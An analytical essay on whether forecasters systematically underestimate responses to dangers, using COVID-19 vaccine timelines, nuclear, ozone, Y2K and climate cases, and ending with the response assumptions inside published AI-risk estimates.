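*Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines* (Kane, Moyer and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 28 vaccine specialists conducted between 23 June and 5 July 2020. Most were academics in Canada, and the group had a median of 25 years' experience. Each gave a best guess, a soonest date and a latest date for three milestones. Carnegie Mellon University's *McGill-CMU Study* (2020) lists the typical answers.

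| Milestone | Soonest | Best guess | Latest | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trial with at least 5,000 participants reports results | December 2020 | March 2021 | July 2021 | November 2020 |
| People at highest risk in the US or Canada can get a vaccine | February 2021 | March or April 2021 | December 2021 | Mid-December 2020 |
| The general public there can get a vaccine | June 2021 | September or October 2021 | July 2022 | Late spring 2021 |

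All three milestones came before the typical expert's soonest date. The experts also gave a 40% probability that the first large North American trial would fail to show that its vaccine worked. They gave a 30% probability that the first widely used vaccine would need a boxed warning, the strongest safety label the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses. The trial succeeded, and the FDA fully approved the Pfizer vaccine in August 2021 without a boxed warning.

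The same team put these questions to about 2,000 members of the American and Canadian public (Kane, Moyer and colleagues, 2022, *Relationship between lay and expert perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine development timelines*). The public's median dates were close to the experts', but 38% of respondents expected general availability before the experts' soonest date. The researchers treated these answers as out of line with expert opinion. The answers turned out to be right, although some of the respondents who gave them believed that a vaccine was already available.

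In October 2020 the Center for Global Development, an American research institute, published *COVID-19 Vaccine Predictions* (McDonnell, Van Exan and colleagues, 2020), which presented a model based on interviews with 16 experts and data on every vaccine under development. The model simulated thousands of possible futures in which each vaccine passed or failed its trials at random, with odds and durations taken mainly from the interviews. It put the probability that a strict regulator would approve at least one vaccine at under 2% by the end of 2020, 50% by the end of April 2021 and 85% by the end of 2021. The forecast excluded emergency authorisations but included conditional approvals, such as the one the European Union granted in December 2020.

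Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts, had been following a similar question since the spring. Open Philanthropy paid it to publish forecasts by people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, according to the foundation's *Forecasting the COVID-19 Pandemic*. These forecasters estimated when the United States would have distributed enough doses of an FDA-approved vaccine for 25 million people. They put the chance of this happening before April 2021 at only 5% in late April and 49% by August, according to an UnHerd article published that month by Saloni Dattani, a doctoral student who also made forecasts.

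McAndrew, Cambeiro and Besiroglu (2021), in *Aggregating probabilistic predictions of the safety, efficacy, and timing*, followed a fourth panel, made up of ten subject experts and eleven of the best forecasters on Metaculus. In June 2020 the panel's median date for the first approval in the United States or Europe, including emergency authorisations, was May 2021. Its median for an American emergency authorisation was February 2021 when asked in August, and January 2021 when asked in September. McAndrew and colleagues call the panel's approval forecast accurate, but that is fair only for the September forecast, since the June median was five months later than the actual approval.

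### Scoring two of the forecasts

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. It runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for complete confidence in the wrong answer, and someone who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25.

Most early vaccines needed two doses, so 25 million people needed about 50 million doses. Reuters' *U.S. distributes 49.9 million doses of COVID-19 vaccines* (2021) shows that the United States was fewer than 70,000 doses short of that on 31 January 2021. By 6 February it had distributed 59.3 million, according to Reuters' *59.3 million doses of COVID-19 vaccines distributed, 39 million administered* (2021). It therefore passed the threshold in the first week of February, almost two months before the forecasters' deadline, so the outcome counts as 1.

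| Date of Good Judgment's forecast | Probability of enough doses by 31 March 2021 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Late April 2020 | 5% | (0.05 − 1)² = 0.90 |
| 25 May 2020 | 9% | (0.09 − 1)² = 0.83 |
| August 2020 | 49% | (0.49 − 1)² = 0.26 |
| September 2020 | 70% | (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09 |
| December 2020 | 98% | (0.98 − 1)² = 0.0004 |

These five scores average about 0.42, so forecasting 50% every time would have scored better. In August, Dattani gave a probability of 59%, which scores 0.17, and named February 2021 as the most likely month.

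The wording of the question may explain a little of the early pessimism. Strictly, an "FDA-approved" vaccine is one with full approval, which no COVID-19 vaccine had until August 2021. But the forecasters can't have read the question that way by December, when they gave a probability of 98%.

The Center for Global Development's figure for 2020 scores at least (0.02 − 1)² = 0.96, close to the worst possible. But Europe approved the vaccine only ten days before the end of the year, and if regulators there and elsewhere had taken two weeks longer, the forecast would have scored almost 0. The Center's other two figures score 0.25 and 0.02. Its model gave even odds of a vaccine by the end of April 2021, about four months too late. That gap is a steadier guide to the size of the error than the scores are.

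Four panels erred in the same direction, and chance is unlikely to explain all four errors, though it could explain one. The errors aren't independent, because the panels were all reading the same trial reports.

General pessimism is also a poor explanation for Good Judgment's mistaken expectation of a slow vaccine, because its forecasters were right to expect a fast epidemic. On 4 February 2020, when the World Health Organization had reports of 25,000 cases, they gave a 77% chance of more than 100,000 by 20 March, according to Bloomberg Businessweek. There were 266,000 by that date.

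### Why the first trial reported so early

The specialists expected high-risk people to get a vaccine within about a month of the first trial results, and the general public about six months later. The actual gaps were about five weeks and five months. They judged these later steps well, so most of their error was in predicting how soon a large trial would report results.

Vaccine makers normally test a vaccine in three phases. They check safety in a few dozen people, then study doses and immune responses in hundreds, then compare the vaccine with a placebo in thousands. Because many vaccines fail, a company usually waits for the results of one phase before paying for the next, and waits for the final results before expanding production. In 2020 companies overlapped the trial phases and made doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked.

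Public money made that possible. Suppose starting production early costs 500 million dollars and the vaccine has a 40% chance of failing. The expected waste is 200 million dollars, which few companies would risk to save a few months. For the American government, this was a small sum compared with the economic damage, because a 1% fall in national output costs more than 500 million dollars a day. *COVID-19 vaccine perceptions in the initial phases of US vaccine roll-out* lists an American deal with AstraZeneca in May of that year and a 472-million-dollar payment to Moderna in July. Pfizer took no American development money, but it had an advance order worth almost two billion dollars.

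The specialists in late June knew about much of this spending. Good Judgment's forecasters seem to have reacted to the news quickly. They lowered their probability that the doses would not be available before April 2022 from 51% on 18 May to 37% a week later. The AstraZeneca deal and encouraging early results from Moderna both came that week, so it is hard to say which mattered more. Forecasters saw governments commit themselves but underestimated how much time this would save.

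The spread of the virus also sped up the trials, because a trial can show that a vaccine works only after enough participants have caught the disease. In the Pfizer trial 170 people fell ill, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccinated group. The groups were about the same size, so the vaccine's efficacy (the share of cases it prevented) was 1 − 8/162, or 95%. If governments had contained the virus, those 170 cases would have taken longer to appear. Dattani pointed out in August that the pandemic was still widespread enough for trials to go quickly. A forecaster who expected restrictions to work better than they did, as Recchia's respondents probably did in April, would also have expected a later vaccine.

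Forecasters also underestimated how effective the vaccines would be. In August, McAndrew's panel expected a vaccine with an emergency authorisation to have an efficacy of about 50%, the minimum the FDA had set. A trial of such a vaccine would have needed more cases, and therefore more time, to give a convincing result. Part of the error in predicting when vaccines would arrive was about biology rather than how hard governments or companies would try.

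### Past vaccines as a guide

A *reference class* is the set of past cases that a forecaster uses to estimate what normally happens. For COVID-19 vaccines, the obvious reference class was earlier vaccines. *Fighting the War Against COVID-19 via Cell-Based Regenerative Medicine* puts their average development time at over ten years, and the Ebola vaccine's at five, even though that project was rushed. In UnHerd in December 2020, Dattani blamed forecasters' pessimism partly on their attachment to these peacetime timelines. McAndrew and colleagues suspect the same cause.

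Past vaccines took so long to develop partly because nobody was in a hurry or paying for speed. Anyone who uses their average development time to forecast a pandemic vaccine is therefore assuming, perhaps without noticing, that people will try no harder than usual. Energy analysts made a similar mistake about solar power.

The specialists foresaw nearly all of the acceleration in vaccine development. If an ordinary vaccine takes 120 months, and they expected this one to reach high-risk people about 15 months after January 2020, they expected the emergency to save 105 months. The actual saving was 109 months. Their four-month error looks large only because thousands of people were dying every day.

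The forecasts for ordinary approval also suggest that forecasters had trouble because of the unusual route. McAndrew's panel estimated when the FDA would approve a vaccine under its standard process. Its median was July 2021 in the August survey and October 2021 in the September one. The FDA approved a vaccine on 23 August 2021, between the two medians.

McDonnell and colleagues gave their experts historical success rates for each trial phase and asked them to adjust these for COVID-19. The experts raised the odds for the first two phases but lowered them for the third, where staying closer to the historical rate would have made their forecast more accurate. Attachment to the past therefore can't explain all the forecasting errors.

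Dattani also suspected that forecasters had listened to experts who were trying to manage expectations. Officials lose more public trust when a vaccine arrives later than they promised than when it arrives earlier. This may explain some public statements, but it fits the surveys less well, because the experts Kane and McDonnell surveyed were giving estimates to researchers and were still months too late. They may have believed the cautious dates that they and their colleagues had been repeating in public.

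### The optimists in government

When Kane's team did its survey, American officials were already talking of vaccines in early 2021. After the results were published, a member of the team said that the experts' dates did not match many "overly optimistic government projections". In their 2022 article, Kane and colleagues acknowledged that the early 2021 date, which the media had repeated, was more accurate than the experts' forecast of autumn. The officials' date was still two or three months too early, while the experts' was too late.

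In a debate on 29 September 2020, President Trump said that the country could have a vaccine before the election on 3 November, as CTV News reported. The FDA authorised the first one 38 days after the election, so he was closer than the specialists, who had expected high-risk people to wait until March or April. But he had an obvious interest in that date, and he had said in February that the virus would disappear, so one fairly good guess was no reason to trust him.

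McDonnell and colleagues built their model partly because most published forecasts came from governments and vaccine companies, which had strong incentives to show progress. That concern was reasonable, and it had been right to discount what the European CFC manufacturers said about substitutes. But the governments and vaccine companies also knew most about the contracts, trial schedules and production lines, so an outsider who dismissed their dates as salesmanship ignored that information too.

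### Making the doses and giving them out

Forecasts also underestimated how quickly manufacturers would produce vaccines. McDonnell and colleagues estimated that manufacturers would need until late 2021 or early 2022 to make enough doses for the world's 50 million health workers, or 100 million at two doses each, and until September 2023 to make enough for everyone. By 13 February 2021, the United States alone had received 69.9 million doses, according to VOA's *More Than 50 Million Doses of COVID-19 Vaccines Administered in US*. By the end of 2021, people around the world had received about nine billion doses, more than half the number needed to give everyone two.

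McAndrew's panel was especially pessimistic about how soon vaccinations would begin. In July 2020, its median forecast was that an approved vaccine would reach 100,000 people in the United States or Europe in September 2021, five months after it expected approval. American clinics had given more than a million doses by Christmas 2020. Some panelists may have taken "approved" to exclude emergency use, which would make the forecast look worse than it was.

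Vaccinations still lagged behind shipments. By the end of January, the United States had distributed almost 50 million doses, but clinics had given 31.1 million, and only 5.7 million people had received a second dose. If Good Judgment had asked about 25 million people receiving both doses, its question would have resolved about a month later, still before the deadline.

Poorer countries waited much longer for vaccines. McDonnell and colleagues counted doses in the order the World Health Organization recommended, starting with health workers everywhere and then people over 65. They did not forecast how long distribution would take or whether governments would follow that order, and governments mostly did not. Rich countries vaccinated healthy young adults while many nurses in Africa had no protection, and at the end of 2021 most people in the poorest countries had not had a first dose.

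The advance orders that helped produce vaccines so quickly also determined who got them first. Many of these contracts were public by the summer of 2020, so a forecaster could have used them to predict that vaccines would arrive quickly and be distributed unequally.

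## What the cases share and where they differ

Nearly all the vaccine forecasters underestimated the response, while the people who ranked countries by readiness in 2019 overestimated it. Comparing forecasts from all five cases helps to show whether such errors tend to go in one direction.

The table leaves out scenarios whose makers deliberately assumed no response, such as the highest emissions pathway and Imperial College's projection of 510,000 deaths. Evidence is strong if a forecaster with no obvious stake wrote down a checkable statement in advance. It is weak if it depends on memory, comes from an interested party, or combines danger and response in a way nobody can separate. Everything else is medium, including promises and plans, which show what people thought feasible but not always what they expected. "Too little" means the forecaster expected a weaker, slower or less effective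 response than the one that came.

| Date | Forecast | Stage | Expected response | What explains the gap | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 to mid-1960s | Reformers: the nuclear powers will disarm | Commitment | Too much | Response | Weak |
| 1948–49 | CIA: with Western controls in place, no Soviet bomb until about 1953 | Effect | Too much | Both | Strong |
| 1960 | US intelligence: allies will go without the bomb while American guarantees hold | Commitment | About right | No gap | Strong |
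| 1961 | Bull: states without the bomb will reject an unequal treaty | Commitment | Too little | Response | Strong |
| 1963 | Kennedy: little hope for the test-ban talks | Commitment | Too little | Response | Weak |
| 1975 | CIA: outsiders can at best delay new nuclear states | Effect | Too little | Both | Strong |
| 1986 | Most observers, as Benedick recalled: no strong ozone treaty | Commitment | Too little | Response | Weak |
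| 1987 | Montreal Protocol: half of CFC production ends by 1999 | Execution | Too little | Both | Medium |
| 1987 | European governments: no workable substitutes for CFCs | Execution | Too little | Response | Weak |
| 1998 | Gartner: critical computer failures in 15% to 66% of organisations | Execution and effect | Unclear | Unclear | Weak |
| 1999 | Rubin: late Year 2000 projects hardly ever catch up | Execution | Too little | Response | Medium |
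| 1999 | Senate committee: federal agencies will miss the deadline | Execution | Too little | Response | Medium |
| Late 2000s | American electricity companies: a federal carbon price | Commitment | Too much | Response | Medium |
| 2009 | IEA: 244 gigawatts of solar panels by 2030 | Execution | Too little | Response | Medium |
| 2009 | IEA: 100 large carbon capture projects by 2020 | Execution | Too much | Response | Medium |
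| 2009 | Rich countries: 100 billion dollars a year in climate finance by 2020 | Execution | Too much | Response | Medium |
| 2009 | Stokman: a weak, voluntary agreement at Copenhagen | Commitment | About right | No gap | Strong |
| 2019 | Global Health Security Index: the US and Britain are best prepared | Recognition | Too much | Response | Medium |
| 2019 | WHO: communities may not accept travel bans | Commitment | Too little | Response | Medium |
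| March 2020 | British officials: the public will soon tire of restrictions | Execution | Too little | Response | Medium |
| April 2020 | Recchia's experts: 30,000 British deaths by December | Effect | Too much | Both | Strong |
| June 2020 | Kane's specialists: first vaccinations in March or April 2021 | Execution | Too little | Both | Strong |

Forecasters expected too little response in 12 rows, too much in seven and about the right amount in two. The lean is in the direction that sleepwalk bias would produce, but it is small. A fair coin would come up heads at least 12 times in 19 tosses about 18% of the time, and the rows are less independent than coin tosses, since Rubin and the senators were judging the same repairs in the same months. In the seven rows with strong evidence, forecasters expected too little in three, too much in two and about the right amount in two.

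The stage of the response makes a clearer difference. Forecasters expected too little in seven of the nine judgeable forecasts about execution, but in only four of the eight about commitment. The two exceptions on execution both rested on loose commitments. Carbon capture relied on a roadmap that nobody had to follow, and climate finance relied on a joint promise that gave no country a fixed share.

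### Which patterns hold

Whether forecasters underrated or overrated a treaty seems to depend more on what governments had to give up than on the treaty's subject. The table doesn't show them consistently underrating treaties on ozone and nuclear weapons and overrating those on climate. Stokman was right about Copenhagen, the Paris Agreement came into force four years ahead of plan, and early reformers were far too hopeful about nuclear disarmament. Forecasters underrated agreements under which most governments gave up something they had doubts about or could replace, such as a nuclear arsenal they had never built or the gas in a refrigerator. They overrated promises to give up something governments still wanted, such as existing warheads, cheap fuel or money. Sorting treaties this way is harder beforehand than afterwards, though Beaton and Maddox recorded what ten governments wanted in 1962.

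Forecasters underrated technical delivery for CFC substitutes, solar panels, vaccines and Year 2000 repairs. Carbon capture is the exception in the table, and there are others outside it. In April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the US health secretary, said she hoped an AIDS vaccine would be ready for testing in about two years, but forty years later no vaccine had been approved. In each of the four successes, but not in Heckler's case, a method already worked on a small scale and someone was willing to pay to repeat it many times. Carbon capture met the first condition but not the second.

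People overestimated governments' readiness for COVID-19 and underestimated the public's compliance, a pattern that holds well for Britain. *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, an online essay from mid-2020, adds evidence from elsewhere. It quotes Tara Kirk Sell, a researcher at the Johns Hopkins centre that had helped to rank the United States first for preparedness, as admitting that she had not had "a lot of faith" in American stay-at-home orders. It also cites the economist Robin Hanson, who wrote on 19 March 2020 that governments copying only a few surface features of China's policy should not have high hopes. Within two months, New Zealand and Germany had suppressed their first waves by copying parts of that policy.

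At least one prediction in the essay was wrong mostly about the danger of the virus rather than the response to it. On 1 March 2020 a commenter, Wei Dai, expected half the world, about 3.9 billion people, to be infected and 190 to 760 million to die. He was therefore assuming that the virus would kill 5% to 20% of those it infected, but Recchia's team later put the worldwide figure at about 0.5%. The essay acknowledges that early data had made the virus look more likely to put people in hospital than it was.

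Gartner's forecast for the Year 2000 problem can't be scored, but Rubin's and the senators' can, because they concerned only the repair work.

### Who made the forecasts

People with a stake in the outcome mostly erred in the direction that suited them. Kennedy wanted support for a test ban and sounded gloomy about what would happen without one, the reformers overrated their own remedy, and governments protecting CFC producers underrated the substitutes. President Trump's vaccine date is a partial exception, since it served his interest but was still more accurate than the specialists' date.

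Officials predicted best in 1960, when American intelligence analysts assessed what other governments wanted, and worst when they judged their own side's defences, such as the controls on uranium ore or Britain's pandemic plans. BBC Future's *Why we find it difficult to recognise a crisis* (2020) describes a similar, well-known finding about individuals. In 1980, the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked more than 200 students to rate their own and other students' chances of events such as owning a home or getting cancer, and found them "unrealistically optimistic" about themselves. The same optimism may explain the officials' errors, but students judging their own lives are very different from a health ministry judging its plans.

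Independent experts were more pessimistic than intelligence analysts about nuclear weapons before 1964, and Yusuf reports a similar split over China's arsenal after the Cold War. Some analysts projected 3,000 to 5,000 Chinese warheads by 2010, and a US House committee report suggested 1,000 on long-range missiles by 2015. In 1999 the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint estimates for the US intelligence agencies, predicted only "tens of missiles" able to reach the United States by 2015. China had about 260 warheads of all kinds in 2015.

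*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence on forecasters who gave probabilities. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997 how likely each of 20 countries, and any terrorist group (as a single entry), was to test a nuclear weapon and declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible changes of national borders. By 2022 the researchers could score all of these forecasts.

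Only India, Pakistan and North Korea had acquired nuclear weapons. The forecasters had overestimated how far the bomb would spread, though specialists did so less than the others. When they gave a probability above 50%, specialists were wrong in 15 of 66 cases (23%) and the others in 37 of 83 (45%). The forecasters underestimated border changes, nine of which happened out of a possible 40. However, only the five-year forecasts were too low by more than chance would explain, and specialists did no better than anyone else. Some of the changes, such as South Sudan's independence, were negotiated, while others, such as Russia's seizure of Crimea, were ones other governments had hoped to deter. Because the forecasters expected too much nuclear proliferation but too few border changes, they weren't simply pessimists.

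These results come from small groups who spent about a minute on each country. Forecasters could only answer in steps of ten percentage points, so they rounded most small risks down to zero. The study is still unusual because the researchers chose the countries before anyone knew the outcome.

### One bias or several errors

The rows for solar power, vaccines and late Year 2000 repairs fit sleepwalk bias best. In each, forecasters extrapolated from the pace of past work, and people then worked faster because the stakes or the subsidies had risen. That is the first of the two causes Schubert proposed.

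Other errors look similar but have different causes. The lists of future nuclear states were too long mainly because their makers assumed that countries able to build nuclear weapons intended to, which exaggerates the danger whether or not anyone responds. The forecasts of China's warheads went wrong in the same way. Two other errors go in the opposite direction from sleepwalk bias. The electricity companies and those who believed in nuclear disarmament assumed that declared intentions would probably be carried out, while the CIA in 1949 and British officials in early 2020 trusted untested defences.

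In 2009 the IEA forecast far too little solar power and far too much carbon capture. This fits Schubert's guess that forecasters expect a similar amount of inaction everywhere. Correcting both forecasts by the agency's average error would have made one of them worse.

*Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* offers a more specific rule than sleepwalk bias. It argues that governments and individuals have a strong aversion to immediate danger, which doesn't help them plan ahead and fades when the threat is no longer in front of them. It says that in countries without a coordinated policy, frightened people stayed at home when cases rose and went out again when cases fell, which kept the average number of people each patient infected close to one. European lockdowns pushed that number down to between 0.6 and 0.8.

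People seem to behave this way as individuals too. In *Why we fail to prepare for disasters*, the British economics journalist Harford (2020) recalls interviewing an epidemiologist in mid-February who thought the virus might infect more than half the world and kill slightly under 1% of those infected. He believed her and worked out that this meant 50 million deaths, but he carried on as usual and didn't buy masks or extra spaghetti. Five weeks later Britain was in lockdown and most people were obeying the rules.

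In *Crises reveal centralisation*, Schubert (2023) suggests another reason why forecasters might underestimate a late response. He thinks people tend to believe power is more dispersed than it is, both within and between countries. Someone who had only seen a government move slowly in ordinary times would then be surprised by how much it could order in an emergency.

The rule about immediate danger explains the COVID-19 rows on travel bans and fatigue, the Year 2000 repairs as the deadline approached, and how quickly governments tightened the Montreal Protocol after the findings of 1988. It does not explain why so few governments built nuclear weapons, since no nuclear disaster had frightened them into restraint, or why solar power grew so fast. It also does not fit the experts of April 2020, who expected too much in the middle of an emergency. The rule covers more of the table than any other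 single explanation, but it takes several explanations to cover the whole table.

### Why the famous cases are a poor sample

People remember the ozone treaty because it worked, and the Year 2000 problem because fixing it took enormous effort. The five cases leave out dangers that people removed early and cheaply, and most dangers that nobody noticed in time. They also can't include a danger that ended civilisation, because nobody would be here to compare the forecasts with what happened.

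Suppose civilisation faced ten dangers in the past century, and each had a 1% chance of ending it in a safer world or a 10% chance in a more dangerous one. We would survive all ten about 90% of the time in the safer world and 35% in the more dangerous one. An observer from another planet could treat our survival as evidence for the safer world. But people on Earth can only see a record in which they survived, and philosophers disagree about whether they can draw the same conclusion.

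The same problem affects forecasters' scores. In 1997 Tetlock also asked how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Proliferation specialists gave average estimates of 5% within ten years and 11% within 25, while the others gave 13% and 18%. No one used one, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if someone had used one before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, with an average penalty of 0.85 against 0.73 on a scale where 1 is the worst possible. They therefore recommend a logarithmic score for catastrophes, which penalizes forecasters much more heavily for giving a tiny probability to something that happens.

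### Warnings that nobody acted on

Smaller disasters do leave survivors, so warnings that people ignored can partly correct the sample. The best-known collection is *Warnings: Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes* (2017) by Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism chief, and R. P. Eddy. In Greek myth, Cassandra foresaw the future but nobody believed her. According to a 2017 review in Shelf Awareness, the book has seven case studies of "accurate visions of looming disasters". They include Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, Hurricane Katrina, the rise of Islamic State, the Fukushima nuclear accident, Bernard Madoff's investment fraud and the near-collapse of the banks in 2008.

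Clarke describes one of them in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*. Ivor van Heerden, the deputy director of a hurricane research centre in Louisiana, modelled storm surges around New Orleans and concluded that the levees could not withstand a storm as strong as Katrina, which flooded the city in 2005. Officials had not entirely ignored the danger. In July 2004 they rehearsed their response to an imaginary hurricane that flooded New Orleans, but they did not strengthen the levees in time. The blog Mal Warwick on Books makes a similar objection to the whole book, arguing that its experts were "anything but ignored", though some had struggled for decades to be heard.

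At Fukushima, too, the plant's owner recognised the threat but did not act on it. In 2008 its engineers calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could reach the site, and managers asked for further study. In *Warnings*, a review in a US military journal, Garber (2017) notes that Clarke and Eddy caution against this kind of half-measure, studying a threat instead of acting on it.

*Predictable Surprises* (Bazerman and Watkins, 2008) uses the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the collapse of the energy company Enron as its model cases. Its three-step account of such failures resembles the stages of response. The MDWiki page on predictable surprises adds the response to Hurricane Katrina and the mortgage crisis, which Clarke and Eddy also cover, and global warming, which is already among the five cases.

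Of the five main cases, only ozone clearly met with an adequate response. Counting the responses to the Year 2000 problem and the spread of nuclear weapons as adequate too raises the share to three in five. Adding the September 11 attacks, Enron and the seven cases from *Warnings*, none of which met with an adequate response, lowers the range from 20–60% to 7–21%, or one to three of 14 cases. But the authors chose these nine cases because the response had failed, so the number of failures depends on how many they included.

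The unheeded warnings are weaker evidence of the direction of forecasting errors. Van Heerden predicted what a hurricane would do to the levees, but the disaster that followed doesn't show that he or anyone else had expected officials to act on his warning. An expert who expected to be ignored, and was, forecast the response correctly. The people who misjudged the response were those who relied on the levees, the sea wall or the financial regulator. They made the same error as British officials in early 2020, which suggests that trust in untested defences is common outside pandemics.

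Most of the nine dangers also struck suddenly or stayed hidden until it was too late to react. In contrast, people had measurements of the thinning ozone layer, a deadline for fixing the Y2K bug and daily case counts for the virus. This difference supports the essay's view that people respond strongly to danger they can see. It also supports Schubert's first two conditions for sleepwalking, which concern speed and visibility. But the comparison is between cases that different authors chose for different purposes.

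### Why a representative sample is hard to draw

When a disaster happens, investigators look for someone who foresaw it, and they usually find one. Suppose that experts issue 1,000 serious warnings, of which 100 are about real dangers, and that officials act on 60 of the real ones and prevent those disasters. The other 40 disasters happen, each with an ignored expert, so someone who studied only the disasters would conclude that officials never listen. Now suppose that officials also act on 300 of the 900 false alarms. No disaster follows in those cases either, so officials appear to have 360 successes and 40 failures, a success rate of 90%, when the true rate is 60%. Calculating the true rate requires knowing which of the 360 dangers were real, and Quiggin and Thomas still dispute whether the Year 2000 problem was.

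The total number of warnings is also unknown. In a comment on Clarke's article, a reader of The Pennsylvania Gazette pointed out that he could create a blog for every major city, predict an economic collapse in each, and be right about a few without deserving credit. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018), written by someone who invests for a living, says that thousands of people as competent as the analyst who foresaw Citigroup's troubles warn about particular companies. The reviewer ignores most of them because their correct and mistaken warnings look too much alike.

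Clarke and Eddy try to solve this with a "Cassandra coefficient", a list of 24 factors for judging a warning before the event. The factors include whether the predicted disaster has ever happened before, whether responsibility for preventing it is spread across too many people, and whether the expert relies on data. When Bayesian Investor applied the list to the warnings about Madoff, only ten factors clearly supported taking them seriously, and one of those was doubtful. The reviewer concluded that the method would have given a correct warning fairly low priority. Another user might have scored the factors differently, which is a problem for a method meant to pick out good warnings.

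Warnings that people heed tend to drop out of the record. In a book review, Bayesian Investor notes that one Japanese nuclear site, Onagawa, was adequately protected against the 2011 tsunami because the company had listened to someone who worried about large waves. Onagawa was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima was. The same tsunami struck both plants, so comparing them gives good evidence that the protection worked, yet few people outside Japan have heard of Onagawa. The reviewer found no difference between the book's successful and unsuccessful warnings, except perhaps that the successful expert was more confident or louder.

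A fairer sample would start from a list drawn up before the outcomes were known, as Tetlock's did. The second half of *Warnings* is such a list, covering pandemics, rising seas, nuclear winter, asteroid impacts, artificial intelligence, gene editing and the spread of internet-connected devices. A pandemic arrived less than three years after the book came out. But Clarke and Eddy picked dangers they thought governments were neglecting, so even if we knew how all seven turned out, we would learn how often neglected dangers become disasters, not how often governments respond to the dangers they face.

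## Which precedents can inform the response assumed in AI risk estimates

Nobody has a representative sample of past dangers, but anyone who estimates the risk from AI has to assume something about how people will react to it. A few estimators state their assumption. Readers have to infer the others' assumptions from their arguments or from the news that changed their minds.

### The response inside the published numbers

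In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord estimated a 1 in 10 chance that unaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, will cause an existential catastrophe within a century. He put the total risk from all causes at 1 in 6. He wrote that these estimates allow for people making substantial efforts as the risks grow, and would have been "substantially higher" if he had assumed business as usual. He left out the higher figures because he thought they would overstate the chance of a catastrophe.

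Ord also hinted at how large a response he expected. He compared the situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which he thought people would remove before pulling the trigger. Two bullets in six chambers make a risk of 1 in 3, and one makes his estimate of 1 in 6, so he seems to have expected the response to roughly halve the total risk. He doesn't say whether he expected the same for AI in particular, but if he did, his business-as-usual figure for AI would be about 1 in 5.

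Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave estimates that look similar but start from a different baseline. In an online discussion he put the risk from misaligned AI at about 10% if longtermists (people who give priority to humanity's long-term future) did nothing, and at about 5% if they acted. Shah expected everyone else to respond in either case, because he thought important decisions draw in many people with different concerns, who together are fairly averse to risk. His 10% therefore includes a response by governments and companies, which a business-as-usual figure leaves out. He called his numbers "very made up", so they are better evidence of his reasoning than of the size of the risk.

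### What twenty-two forecasters assumed

The most detailed evidence on these assumptions comes from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a small study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. In April and May 2023, they brought together 22 people and asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, by 2100. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them forecasters with outstanding records. The other eleven were concerned about AI, and were mostly experts recommended by the study's funder and its wider network. The two groups read, argued and forecast for eight weeks. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the study and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

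The two groups hardly converged. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The researchers chose people who disagreed, so these medians don't represent experts or forecasters in general, but they make the reasons for disagreement easier to see. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, lists four points of disagreement in its summary: how soon AI would far surpass people, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would remain to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

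The sceptics and the concerned participants both argued from precedent about how institutions would respond. The sceptics expected companies and governments to test AI systems thoroughly, and thought that governments usually regulate well. One compared society to an immune system that builds a defence after the first harm, and so thought that an AI doing something bad by 2030 would be no reason to forecast something much worse later. Another cited the Year 2000 problem as a case of experts frightening one another with theories that had little to do with reality. The concerned participants replied that efforts to reduce nuclear risk and limit climate change had not been effective enough, that regulation usually follows an accident, and that competition rewards companies for being less careful.

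Neither side's examples are as clear as they sound. Outsiders still can't tell how much danger the Year 2000 repairs removed. The participant who cited nuclear weapons was thinking mainly of near-launches such as the Cuban missile crisis, and conceded that attempts to stop the spread of the bomb had some effect.

The researchers also asked how likely particular responses were by 2030. The results are some of the few forecasts of responses to AI that specify a date. The researchers then asked how high the risk would be if each response happened, and calculated the risk if it didn't.

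| Event by 2030 | Concerned group | Sceptics | Concerned group's risk if it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government requires testing of AI systems before release | 80% | 10% | 21% | 21% |
| Governments enforce an international pause in AI capabilities research of at least six months | 5% | 3% | 9% | 22% |
| The US and China join an intergovernmental body on AI safety that takes existential risk seriously | 25% | 15% | 17% | 22% |
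| Most people who have thought carefully about alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) agree on a solution in principle | 5% | 5% | 2% | 24% |

All figures are medians of forecasts on which participants spent ten minutes or less. The sceptics' risk estimate was between 0.09% and 0.12% in every row.

The first row is the most surprising. The people who feared AI most thought a testing law was eight times as likely as the sceptics did, so they were fairly optimistic about the recognition and commitment stages. They were pessimistic about effect, expecting a response that would make little difference.

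Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants treated each event as evidence of what the world would be like in 2030. A government might require tests because AI had done something alarming, and the benefit of the tests would then roughly cancel out the bad news. The group could therefore have given identical risks of 21% even if it thought testing useful.

During the study, six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six gave the reactions of governments and the public as their reason. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in research now seemed more likely, and another went from 25% to 20%. The third dropped only three percentage points, from 21% to 18%, after thinking about regulation, and said, "I did not really include this as part of my original model." At least one expert's original estimate had therefore left out the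 response, which is consistent with sleepwalk bias.

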